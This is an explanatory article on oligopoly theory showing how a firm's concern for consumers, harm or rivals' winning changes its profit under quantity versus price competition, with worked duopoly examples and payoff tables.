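# How the Mode of Competition Changes the Effect of Firms' Social Concern

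## Why would a rival back off from one socially concerned firm and fight another?

Oligopoly theory is the economics of markets where a few firms compete and each firm's choices noticeably affect the others. Its standard models assume that every firm tries to make as much profit as it can. Many firms also have other aims. A cooperative wants low prices for its members, and a family brewery may want to avoid harming the local river. Since the 1980s, economists have worked out what happens when such a firm competes with rivals that seek only profit, mostly in research on corporate social responsibility and strategic delegation (hiring managers whose goals differ from the owners'). The same question has recently arisen about competing AI laboratories, some of which say they care about safety.

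How a rival responds to a firm's social concern depends mostly on whether the concern makes the firm a more or less damaging competitor, and whether firms in that market answer aggression with more aggression or with less. A firm with a public commitment to its customers can make a competitor shrink in one market and set off a price war in another. A commitment to curb pollution tends to reverse this pattern.

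### What a firm might care about

The benchmark firm maximizes profit, π (revenue minus cost). Social concern is any weight a firm's objective puts on something besides its own profit. It comes in three kinds here.

Consumer concern is a positive weight on consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm (2017), in *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility*, write the objective as

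V = π + θ × CS

where CS is the consumer surplus of the whole market and θ (theta) is the strength of the concern. At θ = 0 the firm is an ordinary profit maximizer. At θ = 1 it values a dollar saved by a buyer as highly as a dollar of its own profit, even when the buyer shops with the competitor. A firm could also care for its own customers only. In an earlier comparison, Planer-Friedrich and Sahm (2015), in *Why Firms Should Care for all Consumers*, found that both versions commit a firm to larger quantities and that firms with a free choice prefer to care for everybody.

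One real-world example is the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, which in 2012 set up a unit for the least developed countries and tied the unit's incentives to sales volume instead of profit. Its drug prices there fell sharply. The company hoped to gain market share, but other drug companies copied the move and competition grew fiercer.

A firm with harm concern puts a negative weight on the damage caused by the industry's output or speed. Its objective is V = π − δ × H, where π is profit, H is the total damage and δ (delta) is the strength of the concern. A voluntary cap on emissions is similar in practice. For example, NRG Energy, an American power company, pledged to cut its emissions by 50 percent by 2030 and 90 percent by 2050. A cap constrains the firm's choices instead of changing its objective, but it pushes output in the same direction.

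A firm with winner concern counts a rival's victory as a loss beyond the profit it forgoes, so V = π − ω × (the probability that the rival wins), where ω (omega) is the strength of the concern. For example, a publisher might bid for a newspaper partly to keep it from a political opponent. The closest concept in general game theory is spite, a negative weight on the other player's payoff. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) treats spite as altruism with the sign reversed. Winner concern is narrower than spite, because the firm may not mind the rival making money elsewhere.

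### What firms compete over

Two fishing boats that sell at the same harbor auction are in quantity competition, also called Cournot competition. Each skipper decides how much to catch and the auction sets the price. Two pizzerias on one street are in price competition, or Bertrand competition: each prints a menu, and customers decide how many pizzas each one sells. Two newspapers chasing the same scoop are in a winner-take-all race. Both pay for their reporters' time, but the second to publish gets almost nothing for it. (Economists usually have patents in mind.)

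The product alone does not determine whether firms compete on price or quantity. In *Mankiw 9th Edn Chapter 17*, a commentary on a well-known textbook, Hill recalls French economist Joseph Bertrand's 1883 point about producers of spring water. If they choose prices instead of quantities, the market reaches a different outcome, even though the water is the same.

### Reaction functions and their slopes

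A reaction function gives a firm's best choice for each choice its rival might make. For the fishing boats, suppose that the auction price is 1 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the two catches, and that fishing costs nothing. Boat 2 earns (1 − q₁ − q₂) × q₂. Setting the derivative with respect to q₂ to zero gives its reaction function:

q₂ = (1 − q₁) / 2

For every extra ton boat 1 lands, boat 2 does best to land half a ton less. The extra fish lowers the price, so another ton earns boat 2 less.

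For the pizzerias, suppose that pizzeria 2 sells 1 − p₂ + ½p₁ pizzas, again at no cost. It loses customers when its own price rises and gains some when its neighbor's price rises. Its profit is p₂ × (1 − p₂ + ½p₁), and the same calculation gives

p₂ = ½ + ¼p₁

If pizzeria 1 cuts its price by 20 cents, pizzeria 2 does best to cut its own by 5. Pizzeria 2 has already lost some customers to its neighbor, so it gives up 5 cents on fewer sales.

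*Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983; journal version 1985) supplied the terms for this difference. A firm plays more aggressively when it raises its output or lowers its price. Firms' choices are strategic substitutes if more aggressive play by one firm lowers its competitors' marginal profitability, and strategic complements if it raises it. Marginal profitability here means the profit a competitor would gain from being slightly more aggressive itself.

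In mathematical terms the test is the sign of a cross-partial derivative. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two firms' actions. Firm 2's best choice satisfies ∂π₂/∂a₂ = 0, and this has to remain true as a₁ changes. Differentiating the condition gives the slope of firm 2's reaction function:

slope = − (∂²π₂/∂a₁∂a₂) / (∂²π₂/∂a₂²)

The denominator is negative at a maximum, so the slope has the same sign as the cross-partial derivative in the numerator. The cross-partial is −1 for the boats, which gives a slope of −½, and +½ for the pizzerias, which gives a slope of +¼.

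*A differential game analysis of R&D in oligopoly with differentiated goods* (2019) distinguishes two meanings of "substitutes" that are easy to confuse. Goods are substitutes if a higher price for one raises demand for the other, which is true of both the fish and the pizzas. The term "strategic substitutes" describes the firms' choices. With linear demand, outputs are strategic substitutes and prices are strategic complements, even though the goods are substitutes in both cases.

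The mode of competition determines the slope under linear demand and in many other common cases, but not in all. Bulow and his coauthors point out that either mode is compatible with either slope, and they give quantity competition under constant-elasticity demand as a case of strategic complements. In a simple version, buyers at a harbor spend a fixed sum on fish whatever the price, so each boat's revenue is its share of the catch times that sum. A boat with more than half the catch has a positive cross-partial and does best to land *more* when the smaller boat expands, while the smaller boat does best to land less when the larger one expands. Price competition has exceptions too. In *Strategic Investment*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Ellison writes the cross-partial for prices as the sum of two terms. The first is the gain in customers when the rival's price rises, which is positive. The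 second depends on how the rival's price changes customers' sensitivity to the firm's own price, and it can be negative and large enough to reverse the slope.

In races, where firms choose how much effort to make, knowing the mode of competition is even less help in predicting whether a rival will back off or fight. The slope of the rival's response depends on the details of the race, including who is ahead.

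### The rule for commitments

A rival will respond to a firm's social concern only if it believes that the concern will govern how the firm competes. The concern must therefore be a commitment, meaning a prior choice that rivals can see and that the firm cannot easily reverse. A new factory is one example and a product design is another. Ellison describes a phone with a particular charging port, which its maker cannot "undesign" once the phones are out. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the background paper to Tirole's Nobel prize, prices and quantities have much less commitment value because firms can change them so easily. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm have in mind two devices that are harder to undo, a corporate charter and a manager with well-known convictions.

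The general rule for such commitments comes from Fudenberg and Tirole (1984), in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*. Firm 1 first chooses a commitment of strength k, which here stands for θ or δ. Firm 2 sees it. Then both firms choose their actions, a₁ and a₂. A social concern does not by itself cost or earn anything, so it affects firm 1's profit only through the two actions:

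dπ₁/dk = (∂π₁/∂a₁)(da₁/dk) + (∂π₁/∂a₂)(da₂/dk)

The first term is the direct effect, the profit that firm 1 gives up by changing its own behavior while the rival's stays the same. The second is the strategic effect, the profit firm 1 gains or loses because the rival responds.

At k = 0 the direct effect is zero, because a profit maximizer is already at the top of its profit curve, where the curve is flat and a small step to either side barely reduces profit. The strategic effect usually isn't zero there. Heifetz and his coauthors proved a very general version of this result. In almost every game with continuous choices, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goals away from its own payoff, some degree of the distortion benefits the player, provided that the others can see it. That degree may be negative, since a little spite usually lowers a player's payoff in games where a little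 altruism raises it. As the concern grows, so does the direct loss, so even a profitable concern raises profit only up to a point.

The sign of the strategic effect follows in two steps. The rival moves along its own reaction function, so da₂/dk equals the slope of that function times da₁/dk. And in most markets the two firms affect each other in the same direction (each boat dislikes the other's catch, each pizzeria likes the other's high prices), so ∂π₁/∂a₂ has the same sign as ∂π₂/∂a₁. Putting these together:

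sign of strategic effect = sign of (∂π₂/∂a₁ × da₁/dk) × sign of the rival's slope

The expression in brackets is the effect of the commitment on the *rival's* profit. The commitment makes firm 1 tough if this effect is negative and soft if it is positive. Ellison stresses that these labels depend on the rival's profit, not on whether firm 1 gains. A tough commitment produces a gain for firm 1 when reaction curves slope downward, because the product of two negatives is positive, and a loss when they slope upward.

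### Where each concern falls

Consumer concern usually makes a firm tough. A firm that values its buyers' surplus sells more or charges less than a profit maximizer would, which takes business from the rival. In the fishing example with θ added, Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's reaction function for boat 1 becomes q₁ = (1 − (1 − θ)q₂) / (2 − θ), which is higher than before at every level of q₂. Harm concern usually makes a firm soft, because the firm produces less or charges more, and the rival gains customers. The table combines these labels with the usual slopes and adds Fudenberg and Tirole's nicknames for the strategy a profit-seeking firm would follow in each cell.

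| | Quantity competition (reactions slope down) | Price competition (reactions slope up) |
|---|---|---|
| **Consumer concern (tough)** | The firm produces more and the rival cuts its output. The response raises the firm's profit, so it pays to look tough: the "top dog." | The firm charges less and the rival cuts its price too. The response lowers the firm's profit, so it pays to hold back: the "puppy dog." |
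| **Harm concern (soft)** | The firm produces less and the rival expands its output. The response lowers the firm's profit, so it pays to avoid softness: the "lean and hungry look." | The firm charges more and the rival raises its price too. The response raises the firm's profit, so it pays to look soft: the "fat cat." |

The table in the original article has a misprint in the row for downward slopes, which Rasmusen (2001) corrects in his notes on the paper.

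A rival can back off on price and still sell more. When a harm-concerned pizzeria raises its price, its neighbor raises its own price by less, so the neighbor sells more pizzas at a better margin.

Emission caps illustrate the bottom row without assuming linear demand. Hirose, Lee and Matsumura (2020), in *Noncooperative and Cooperative Environmental Corporate Social Responsibility*, model two profit-seeking firms that can each promise a ceiling on emissions and must pay to clean up anything above it. The promise raises the cost of producing another unit. Under quantity competition, the capped firm produces less and its rival expands, so neither firm adopts a cap on its own. Under price competition, the capped firm raises its price and its rival does too, so both adopt caps voluntarily. The flat top of the profit curve matters here as well, because in their model the first bit of cleanup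 costs almost nothing, while the rival's higher price raises the firm's profit from the start. They also find that an industry association would impose caps even under quantity competition, because capping every firm restricts output much as a cartel would.

These classifications have exceptions. Under price competition, harm concern becomes tough if the rival is dirty enough. In the pizzeria example, when pizzeria 1 raises its price and loses ten customers, five of them go next door. If a pizza from next door does more than twice as much damage as one from pizzeria 1, the price rise increases total harm, so a firm that cares about total harm will charge less than a profit maximizer to draw customers away from its rival. The form of a promise also matters. Hirose and his coauthors find that a promise about emissions per unit of output restrains competition less than a cap on total emissions,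 because the per-unit promise lets the firm emit more as it sells more.

Winner concern generally makes a firm tough, because the firm tries harder to come first, which lowers the rival's chance of winning. But it has no fixed place in the table, because the slope in a race can be positive or negative.

### When the aim is to keep a rival out

So far we have assumed that the rival will stay in the market. Suppose instead that it is still deciding whether to enter, and that entry costs it E. It will enter only if its profit after entry would exceed E. To keep it out, the incumbent must push that profit below E. Ellison describes strategic entry deterrence as "just about hurting your rival," and a tough commitment by definition lowers the rival's profit.

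The slope of the rival's response doesn't matter if the rival never enters, because there is then no response. A consumer-minded pizzeria suffers from the price cuts it provokes from an established competitor, but a competitor that never opens has no prices to cut. The Royal Swedish Academy makes the same point about investments that lower a firm's costs. Under price competition, an incumbent that expects a rival to enter does well to keep its costs somewhat high, so that both firms' prices stay up. An incumbent that wants to keep rivals out may instead cut its costs further than the savings alone would justify.

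Deterring entry this way means giving up some profit. The incumbent's charter still binds it after the threat has passed, and a monopolist that puts weight on consumer surplus sells more than the profit-maximizing amount. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm work out when deterrence is worthwhile, assuming that any entrant would compete in quantities. If the entry cost is very high, no firm would enter anyway, so the incumbent adopts no consumer concern. If the cost is in a middle range, the incumbent adopts just enough to keep the entrant out. If the cost is low, deterrence would sacrifice too much profit, so the incumbent lets the other firm in. Both then adopt some consumer concern, the incumbent more than the entrant.

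Part of the table can also fail when new firms are able to enter. Etro (2006), in *Aggressive leaders*, considers a market where firms keep entering until the last one just breaks even. If the leader makes itself soft to raise prices across the market, the higher prices attract more entrants, who compete the gain away. If it makes itself tough, fewer firms enter and the leader gets a bigger share. In Etro's model, the leader's commitment changes how many firms enter but not how each entrant behaves, so a leader gains from being aggressive under price competition just as it does under quantity competition. The fat cat and puppy dog strategies therefore work only if some barrier keeps the number of firms roughly constant.

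### Sincere and strategic concern

The owners in Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's model want profit, and they choose θ only for its effect on the other firm's output. They are like a board that writes a mission into the charter because an adviser has shown that it will make competitors back off, rather than a founder who does so because she believes in it.

If a rival believes a firm's social charter, it reacts the same way whether the firm adopted the charter sincerely or for profit. The rival's own profit depends on what the other firm will produce or charge, so motives do not appear in its reaction function. The rival does have to judge whether the concern will govern the firm's later decisions, so it responds less to a commitment that is hidden or doubtful. Sincerity can matter indirectly here, since a board that adopted a mission for profit has a reason to drop it once it no longer raises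 profit.

A third possibility is that no one adopts the concern for strategic reasons. The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that competition eliminates firms that fail to maximize profit, whatever their managers intend. Heifetz and his coauthors reply that competition can do the opposite in strategic settings. If a visible concern leads rivals to act in ways that benefit the firms that hold it, those firms earn more than pure profit maximizers and displace them. A sincere owner can then be in business partly because of a conviction that was never meant to raise profit. Their general result assumes that rivals observe the concern perfectly, though they also work through an example in which noisy observation is enough.

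Sincerity makes a larger difference to how the firm itself should judge the outcome. The table measures gains in profit, but an owner who truly cares about consumers also values their benefit, which can move in the opposite direction. When the consumer-minded boat lands an extra ton, its rival lands half a ton less, which raises the boat's profit but halves the benefit to buyers. When the consumer-minded pizzeria cuts its price, the neighbor's matching cut hurts its profit but gives customers a second discount. An owner who cares about harm would likewise count the rival's effect on it. If a boat holds back a ton to protect the fishery, its competitor lands half of that ton, and the fishery ends up worse off if the competitor's methods do more than twice the damage per ton. Under price competition, the rival's higher price reduces total sales a little further, which helps both the cause and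 the firm's profit.

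## What happens when firms compete in quantities?

Farmers decide in spring how much to plant, and airlines order planes years before they sell the seats, so both are more like the fishing boats than the pizzerias. Building computing capacity for AI may be similar, as a later section discusses. A worked example shows how much a rival in such a market cuts its output when it faces a consumer-minded firm, and how much it raises its output when it faces a harm-minded one.

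### The model without social concern

The fishing boats sold identical fish. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm also study a version in which the two firms' products can differ. Firm i's price is

p_i = 1 − q_i − γq_j

where q_i is its own output and q_j is the other firm's. The parameter γ (gamma) measures how closely the products compete. At γ = 1 they are identical. At γ = 0 neither firm's output affects the other's price. If γ is negative they are complements, like fish and chips, and more of one raises the price of the other. The example here uses γ = 0.8, for close but imperfect substitutes, and neither firm has any costs.

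Suppose that both firms want only profit. Firm 2 earns (1 − q₂ − 0.8q₁) × q₂, and setting the derivative to zero gives its reaction function:

q₂ = 0.5 − 0.4q₁

Firm 1's condition is the same with the labels swapped. Both conditions hold only when each firm sells 1/2.8, or 0.357. The price is then also 0.357, and each firm earns 0.128.

### One consumer-minded firm

Now let firm 1 put a weight θ on consumer surplus, which in this model is ½(q₁² + q₂² + 2γq₁q₂). Selling one more unit lowers firm 1's own price by 1 and its rival's price by γ, so buyers gain q₁ + γq₂. Firm 1 therefore chooses the output at which

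1 − 2q₁ − γq₂ + θ(q₁ + γq₂) = 0

which gives the reaction function

q₁ = (1 − γ(1 − θ)q₂) / (2 − θ)

With θ = 0.2, this becomes q₁ = (1 − 0.64q₂) / 1.8. Firm 2 still wants only profit, so its reaction function is unchanged. Solving the two equations together gives the second row of the table. The third row is for a harm-minded firm, discussed below.

| | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 | Consumer surplus |
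|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No concern** | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.230 |
| **Firm 1 has consumer concern, θ = 0.2** | 0.440 | 0.324 | 0.132 | 0.105 | 0.264 |
| **Firm 1 has harm concern, δ = 0.05** | 0.327 | 0.369 | 0.124 | 0.136 | 0.218 |

Firm 1 earns more than before although it has stopped trying to maximize profit. If firm 2 had kept its output at 0.357, firm 1's expansion would have reduced its own profit to 0.121. But firm 2 cuts its output by 0.033, which raises firm 1's price and brings its profit up to 0.132. Firm 2 makes this cut because selling less is now its most profitable choice, as it was for the second fishing boat.

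A weight of 0.2 is almost exactly the most profitable one for firm 1 in this example. Above about 0.37, firm 1 earns less than it would with no concern, and at θ = 0.5 its profit falls to 0.116. Kopel and Brand (2012), in *Socially responsible firms and endogenous choice of strategic incentives*, found the same rise and fall in a model where both firms can hire managers to set output. They conclude that it pays to take stakeholders' interests into account, "but not too much." They also found that if the two firms have similar costs, the concerned firm has the larger market share and the higher profit. However, a firm can earn more than its rival and still lose from its concern. At θ = 0.5, firm 1 earns far more than firm 2, whose profit is 0.068, but both earn less than they would if firm 1 had no concern.

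*What Do Shareholders Want?* reports a survey experiment in which the median person was indifferent between $0.44 of profit and $1 of consumer surplus, which corresponds to θ = 0.44. In the example, a firm with this θ would earn 0.122, slightly less than a pure profit maximizer. If the two products were identical, it would earn 0.123, while a pure profit maximizer would earn 0.111, so even a fairly strong social concern can raise a firm's profit when the products are similar enough.

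All of this requires firm 2 to know θ before it sets its output. Kopel and Brand (2013), in *Why Do Socially Concerned Firms Provide Low-powered Incentives to Their Managers?*, suggest that rivals can infer a manager's convictions from past jobs and decisions. In their model, a firm with a strong enough social concern does best by hiring a manager who shares that concern and paying them a fixed salary. The profit-maximizing rival bases part of its manager's pay on sales revenue, which is another way to commit to a high output.

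### When both firms can adopt the concern

For example, when the products are identical (γ = 1) and neither firm has social concern, each sells 1/3 and earns 1/9. If only firm 1 can adopt consumer concern, its most profitable weight is θ = 1/3. It then sells 1/2 and earns 1/8, while firm 2 sells 1/4 and earns 1/16. Firm 1 would get the same result if it chose its output first and firm 2 then responded, which economists call Stackelberg leadership. No commitment can earn firm 1 more as long as firm 2 follows its reaction function.

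The best weight follows a simple rule when products are identical:

best θ₁ = (units firm 2 withdraws for each unit firm 1 adds) × (firm 1's market share)

Here that is ½ × ⅔ = ⅓.

But firm 2's owners can make the same calculation. Once firm 2 is consumer-minded too, it cuts its output by only (1 − θ₂) / (2 − θ₂) of a unit, less than half, for each unit that firm 1 adds. It cuts less because it also cares about firm 1's customers, and the more they buy, the more they gain from a lower price. Firm 1 also has a smaller market share than before, so its best weight falls. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm find that both firms settle at θ = (5 − √17)/4, or about 0.22, and earn 0.086 each.

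Andaluz and Jarne rederive these figures in *Static and Dynamic Approaches to Corporate Social Responsibility as a Strategic Tool* and present them as a game between the owners. In the version below, each owner either commits to profit alone or adopts the most profitable level of consumer concern. Each cell lists firm 1's profit first.

| | Firm 2 wants only profit | Firm 2 adopts consumer concern |
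|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 wants only profit** | 0.111, 0.111 | 0.063, 0.125 |
| **Firm 1 adopts consumer concern** | 0.125, 0.063 | 0.086, 0.086 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each owner earns more by adopting the concern, whatever the other does, but when both adopt it, both earn less than if neither had. Consumer surplus rises from 0.222 to 0.305. The dilemma is milder when γ = 0.8, with each firm choosing a weight of about 0.16 and earning 0.113 instead of 0.128.

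Owners could also commit to high output by rewarding managers for sales revenue, an older idea in the strategic delegation literature. Andaluz and Jarne compare the two approaches and find that giving weight to consumer surplus is the better choice whichever one the rival picks. If both owners reward revenue, each firm earns 0.080, a little less than the 0.086 it earns with consumer concern.

Firms have less reason to adopt a social concern when they face more competitors. In Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's model, the weight each firm chooses to put on its social concern is about 0.20 with three firms and 0.09 with ten, because each firm's share of the market shrinks. The weight never reaches zero, yet many real firms show no social concern. One explanation Planer-Friedrich and Sahm offer is that making the concern credible costs money, for instance for a certified label or an annual report.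 If there are two otherwise identical firms and this cost is between about 0.004 and 0.014, there is an equilibrium in which only one firm pays it, because that firm's large output makes the expense not worthwhile for the other.

### One harm-minded firm

Return to γ = 0.8 and suppose that firm 1 cares about damage instead, counting a loss of 0.05 for every unit the industry sells. It behaves as if it paid a private tax of 0.05 per unit:

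q₁ = (0.95 − 0.8q₂) / 2

Firm 1 also dislikes the damage from firm 2's output, but it takes that output as given when it sets its own, so this damage does not affect how much firm 1 produces.

Firm 1 cuts its output from 0.357 to 0.327. Firm 2 expands to 0.369, replacing 40 percent of firm 1's cut, so industry output falls by only 0.018. Firm 1's profit drops to 0.124 and firm 2's rises to 0.136. Most of firm 1's loss comes from firm 2's expansion. If firm 2 had not changed its output, firm 1 would still be earning 0.127.

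If both firms had the same harm concern, each would sell 0.339 and earn 0.132, more than if neither had it. This reverses the dilemma over consumer concern, because the firms would gain from adopting harm concern together but each loses by adopting it alone. This is also why the industry association in Hirose and colleagues' model would impose emission caps that no member would choose for itself. They show that as long as a firm's own cap restricts it, loosening the cap raises its profit, however strict the cap is. In their linear example, the association's cap raises welfare only if each unit of emissions is harmful enough that the benefit of cutting emissions outweighs what buyers lose from the higher price.

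An owner interested only in profit might even want a manager who places a negative weight on the environment. Xu, Zhao and Lee (2025), in *Endogenous choice of environmental corporate social responsibility in a mixed duopoly*, find that when a state-owned firm and a private firm compete in quantities, the private owner gives its manager a negative environmental incentive.

Real firms can clean up their production as well as reduce it. *Strategic vs. altruistic Corporate Social Responsibility* (Borsenberger, Cremer and colleagues, 2025) models two firms, such as parcel delivery companies, that choose both their output and their emissions per unit. When both want only profit, each sells 9.20 units and earns 84.7. If one takes 30 percent of the social cost of emissions into account, it switches to a cleaner, more expensive technology and sells 8.43 units. Its rival then sells 9.39 units and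 earns 88.3, without becoming any cleaner. Total emissions fall by about 5 percent. Social welfare also falls slightly, because the firms were already selling less than would be best for society.

The harm-minded firm cuts its output much more when each additional ton of emissions does more damage than the last. In one such case, its sales fall to 4.42 and its rival's profit rises to 108. If the firm instead tries to maximize social welfare, it stops producing, its dirtier rival becomes a monopolist, and welfare drops from 274 to 194. This happens because the firm takes its rival's output as given. The rival already emits so much that any further emissions seem too damaging, and the firm does not consider that its own withdrawal is why the rival produces so much.

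### Keeping firms out and pushing them out

For an incumbent that wants to deter an entrant, Planer-Friedrich and Sahm calculate how much consumer concern is just enough when the products are identical. If entering costs E, the incumbent needs

θ = 1 − 2E − 2√(E(1 + E))

At an entry cost of E = 0.05, the concern needed to deter entry is 0.44. The incumbent then sells 0.642 and earns 0.230, compared with 0.250 for a monopolist that faces no threat and 0.097 if it lets the other firm in. Deterrence is worthwhile as long as the entry cost is above about 0.0034. The incumbent needs no concern once E exceeds 1/8, the most an entrant could earn by adopting consumer concern itself against an incumbent that had none.

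Buyers do not always benefit from a consumer-minded monopolist. At E = 0.05, they would be better off with two profit-seeking firms, which would sell 0.667 in total. At E = 0.02, the incumbent needs a weight of 0.67 to keep the entrant out, and it sells 0.754, which is more than the two firms would sell, so buyers gain.

Consumer concern can drive firms out of the market if they have fixed costs. Suppose each firm pays 0.035 to stay open. Without social concern, the market supports four firms, each earning 0.040 before that cost. If all firms can adopt consumer concern, three firms would earn only 0.034 each, so just two survive. They earn 0.086 each and sell 0.78 in total, slightly less than the 0.80 that the four firms sold. Buyers therefore pay a higher price than they would if firms had no social concern. Society as a whole is still better off in this example, because it pays two sets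 of fixed costs instead of four.

Consumer concern also makes a firm with higher production costs easier to drive out of the market. In Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's model, one firm produces at no cost and the other pays c per unit. The higher-cost firm survives as long as c is below 1/2 when neither firm has consumer concern, but only below 1/3 when both can adopt it. Extra output costs the efficient firm less, so it chooses a higher level of concern and increases its advantage.

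### Complementary products

Suppose that one firm sells fish and the other sells chips, with γ = −0.8. Firm 2's reaction function becomes

q₂ = 0.5 + 0.4q₁

Outputs are now strategic complements. More fish makes people willing to pay more for chips, so the chip seller expands.

Without concern, each firm sells 0.833 and earns 0.694. If the fish seller puts a weight of 0.2 on consumer surplus, it sells 0.855 and the chip seller increases its output to 0.842. Their profits rise to 0.700 and 0.709. The chip seller gains more because it benefits from a bigger fish market without selling fish more cheaply. Two profit-seeking firms in this position sell too little even to maximize their joint profit, because each ignores how its output benefits the other, and consumer concern partly corrects this. If both firms choose their most profitable weights, each earns 0.767 instead of 0.694, so there is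 no prisoner's dilemma. Under Fudenberg and Tirole's rule, the firm still gains because consumer concern is now a soft commitment and the rival's reaction curve slopes upward.

### How one firm's concern affects the other's

The slope of firm 2's reaction function in outputs shows how firm 2 changes its sales when firm 1 sells more. This slope can have the opposite sign from the slope of its reaction function in concern, which shows whether firm 2's owners want a stronger or weaker concern when firm 1 adopts a stronger one.

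With identical products and a weight θ on consumer surplus, both slopes are negative. The best reply to a rival with no concern is θ = 1/3. The best reply to 1/3 is 1/6, the best reply to 1/6 is about 0.25, and further replies converge to 0.22. If one firm chooses first, it raises its weight to 0.48 and the other lowers its weight to 0.11. The leader earns 0.097 and the follower 0.045.

Hino and Zennyo (2015), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Strategic Relationships*, change what the firms care about. A manager in their model maximizes (1 − α) × profit + α × welfare, where welfare is consumer surplus plus the profits of both firms. For identical products with no costs the reaction function is

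q₁ = (1 − q₂) / (2 − α₁)

A firm still cuts its output when its rival produces more. The cut gets larger as the firm's social concern grows, and at α = 1 the firm withdraws a full unit for every unit its rival adds, because it only wants the market to be fully supplied and does not mind who supplies it. Since a rival that cares more about welfare gives up more output, an owner gains more by committing to high output against it. The owner's best weight on welfare is α₁ = 1/(2 − α₂), which rises with α₂.

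If the rival has no social concern, the best reply is α = 1/2. The best reply to 1/2 is 2/3, then 3/4, then 4/5. The weights keep rising until both firms care only about welfare, the price equals the cost of production, and neither firm makes any profit. Both owners wanted only money, but they reach the outcome a welfare-minded government would choose. At the first step, a firm with α = 1/2 facing a pure profit maximizer sells 1/2 and earns 1/8, as it would with θ = 1/3 on consumer surplus. The two kinds of concern lead to different results only when the rival can adopt one too.

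The order in which owners choose also matters. The first owner to choose does best by adopting no welfare concern, because the second would respond to any concern with a stronger one. The second owner then chooses α = 1/2 and earns 1/8, twice as much as the first.

A similar escalation occurs when each firm cares only for its own customers. The reaction functions are the same as Hino and Zennyo's, with the weight on the firm's own customers in place of α, so each firm again responds to its rival's stronger concern by strengthening its own. Firms in Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's model therefore prefer to care for all firms' customers, because a rival responds to that broader concern by reducing its own.

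## What happens when firms compete in prices?

A pizzeria can change its prices overnight and then bake as many pizzas as customers order. Phone companies and sellers of access to AI models, which a later section discusses, can often do much the same. When the firms in the last section's example compete in prices instead, the two main results reverse, so consumer concern lowers a firm's profit and harm concern raises it.

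### The same market with prices

Demand is the same as before, with γ = 0.8 and no costs. Solving the two price equations for the outputs gives firm 1's sales at any pair of prices:

q₁ = (0.2 − p₁ + 0.8p₂) / 0.36

If both firms care only about profit, firm 1's reaction function is p₁ = 0.1 + 0.4p₂ and firm 2's is p₂ = 0.1 + 0.4p₁. In equilibrium, each firm charges 0.167, sells 0.463 and earns 0.0772. When the same firms competed in quantities, each charged 0.357 and earned 0.128.

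*The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) traces this gap to what each firm assumes about its rival. If firm 1 expects its rival's output to stay fixed, it has to lower its price by 1 to sell one more unit. If it expects its rival's price to stay fixed, a cut of 0.36 is enough, because some of the new customers come from the rival. Undercutting is therefore more tempting when firms compete in prices, and both end up charging less.

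### One consumer-minded firm

With a weight θ on consumer surplus, firm 1's reaction function becomes

p₁ = (1 − θ)(0.2 + 0.8p₂) / (2 − θ)

The second row of the table uses θ = 0.2. The third row is for the harm-minded firm from the last section.

| | Price of firm 1 | Price of firm 2 | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
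| **No concern** | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.463 | 0.463 | 0.0772 | 0.0772 | 0.386 |
| **Firm 1 has consumer concern, θ = 0.2** | 0.145 | 0.158 | 0.504 | 0.439 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | 0.400 |
| **Firm 1 has harm concern, δ = 0.05** | 0.173 | 0.169 | 0.452 | 0.470 | 0.0780 | 0.0794 | 0.382 |

The consumer-minded firm still earns more than its rival, but less than it would with no concern for consumers. Most of the loss comes from firm 2 changing its price in response. If firm 2 had kept its price at 0.167, firm 1 would have earned 0.0759.

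Firm 2 cuts its price by about 5 percent, yet its sales also fall by about 5 percent. Whether it appears to compete more or less aggressively therefore depends on whether one looks at its price or its sales.

Firm 2's price and sales both fall under either mode of competition, so even together they don't distinguish the two. The modes differ in what would have happened if firm 2 had not responded. Under price competition, its sales would have dropped to 0.415, but it cuts its price and wins back half of the customers it lost, taking them from firm 1. Under quantity competition, its price would have dropped from 0.357 to 0.291, but it cuts its output, which brings the price back up to 0.324 and leaves firm 1 more room to sell.

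### Why profit-seeking owners choose no consumer concern

Planer-Friedrich and Sahm prove that the best weight on consumer surplus is zero under price competition, however close the substitutes, as long as the products are not identical. They work out both firms' prices for any pair of weights, substitute them into firm 1's profit, and differentiate with respect to θ₁. The profit that firm 1 loses from slightly more concern is proportional to

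θ₁(2 − θ₂) + γ²(1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)

The first term is the direct effect, which is zero when θ₁ is zero because the profit curve is flat at its peak. The second term is the strategic effect, the profit firm 1 loses when its rival cuts its price, and it is positive even when θ₁ is zero. Neither term is negative for weights between 0 and 1, so whatever weight firm 2 has chosen, firm 1 does best with no social concern.

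Planer-Friedrich and Sahm point out that an earlier model gave the same answer when owners could choose only between pure profit and a fixed level of concern. In the example, suppose the only choices are 0 and 0.2. Against a profit-seeking rival, firm 1 earns 0.0772 without the concern and 0.0731 with it. Against a consumer-minded rival, it earns 0.0694 without and 0.0661 with. Each owner does best by choosing pure profit, and both firms earn more when both owners choose it, so the prisoner's dilemma that arose with quantities does not occur here.

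The formula contains γ², so the result also covers complements. In the example of the fish seller and the chip seller, with γ = −0.8, the fish seller lowers its price from 0.643 to 0.560 if it adopts θ = 0.2. More people then want chips, so the chip seller raises its price to 0.676. The fish seller's profit falls from 1.148 to 1.087, while the chip seller's rises to 1.270. If both adopted the concern, each would earn 1.209, more than with no concern, but either could then earn more by dropping it. With complements, then, the firms do face a dilemma, which keeps them from adopting a concern that would benefit them and their customers.

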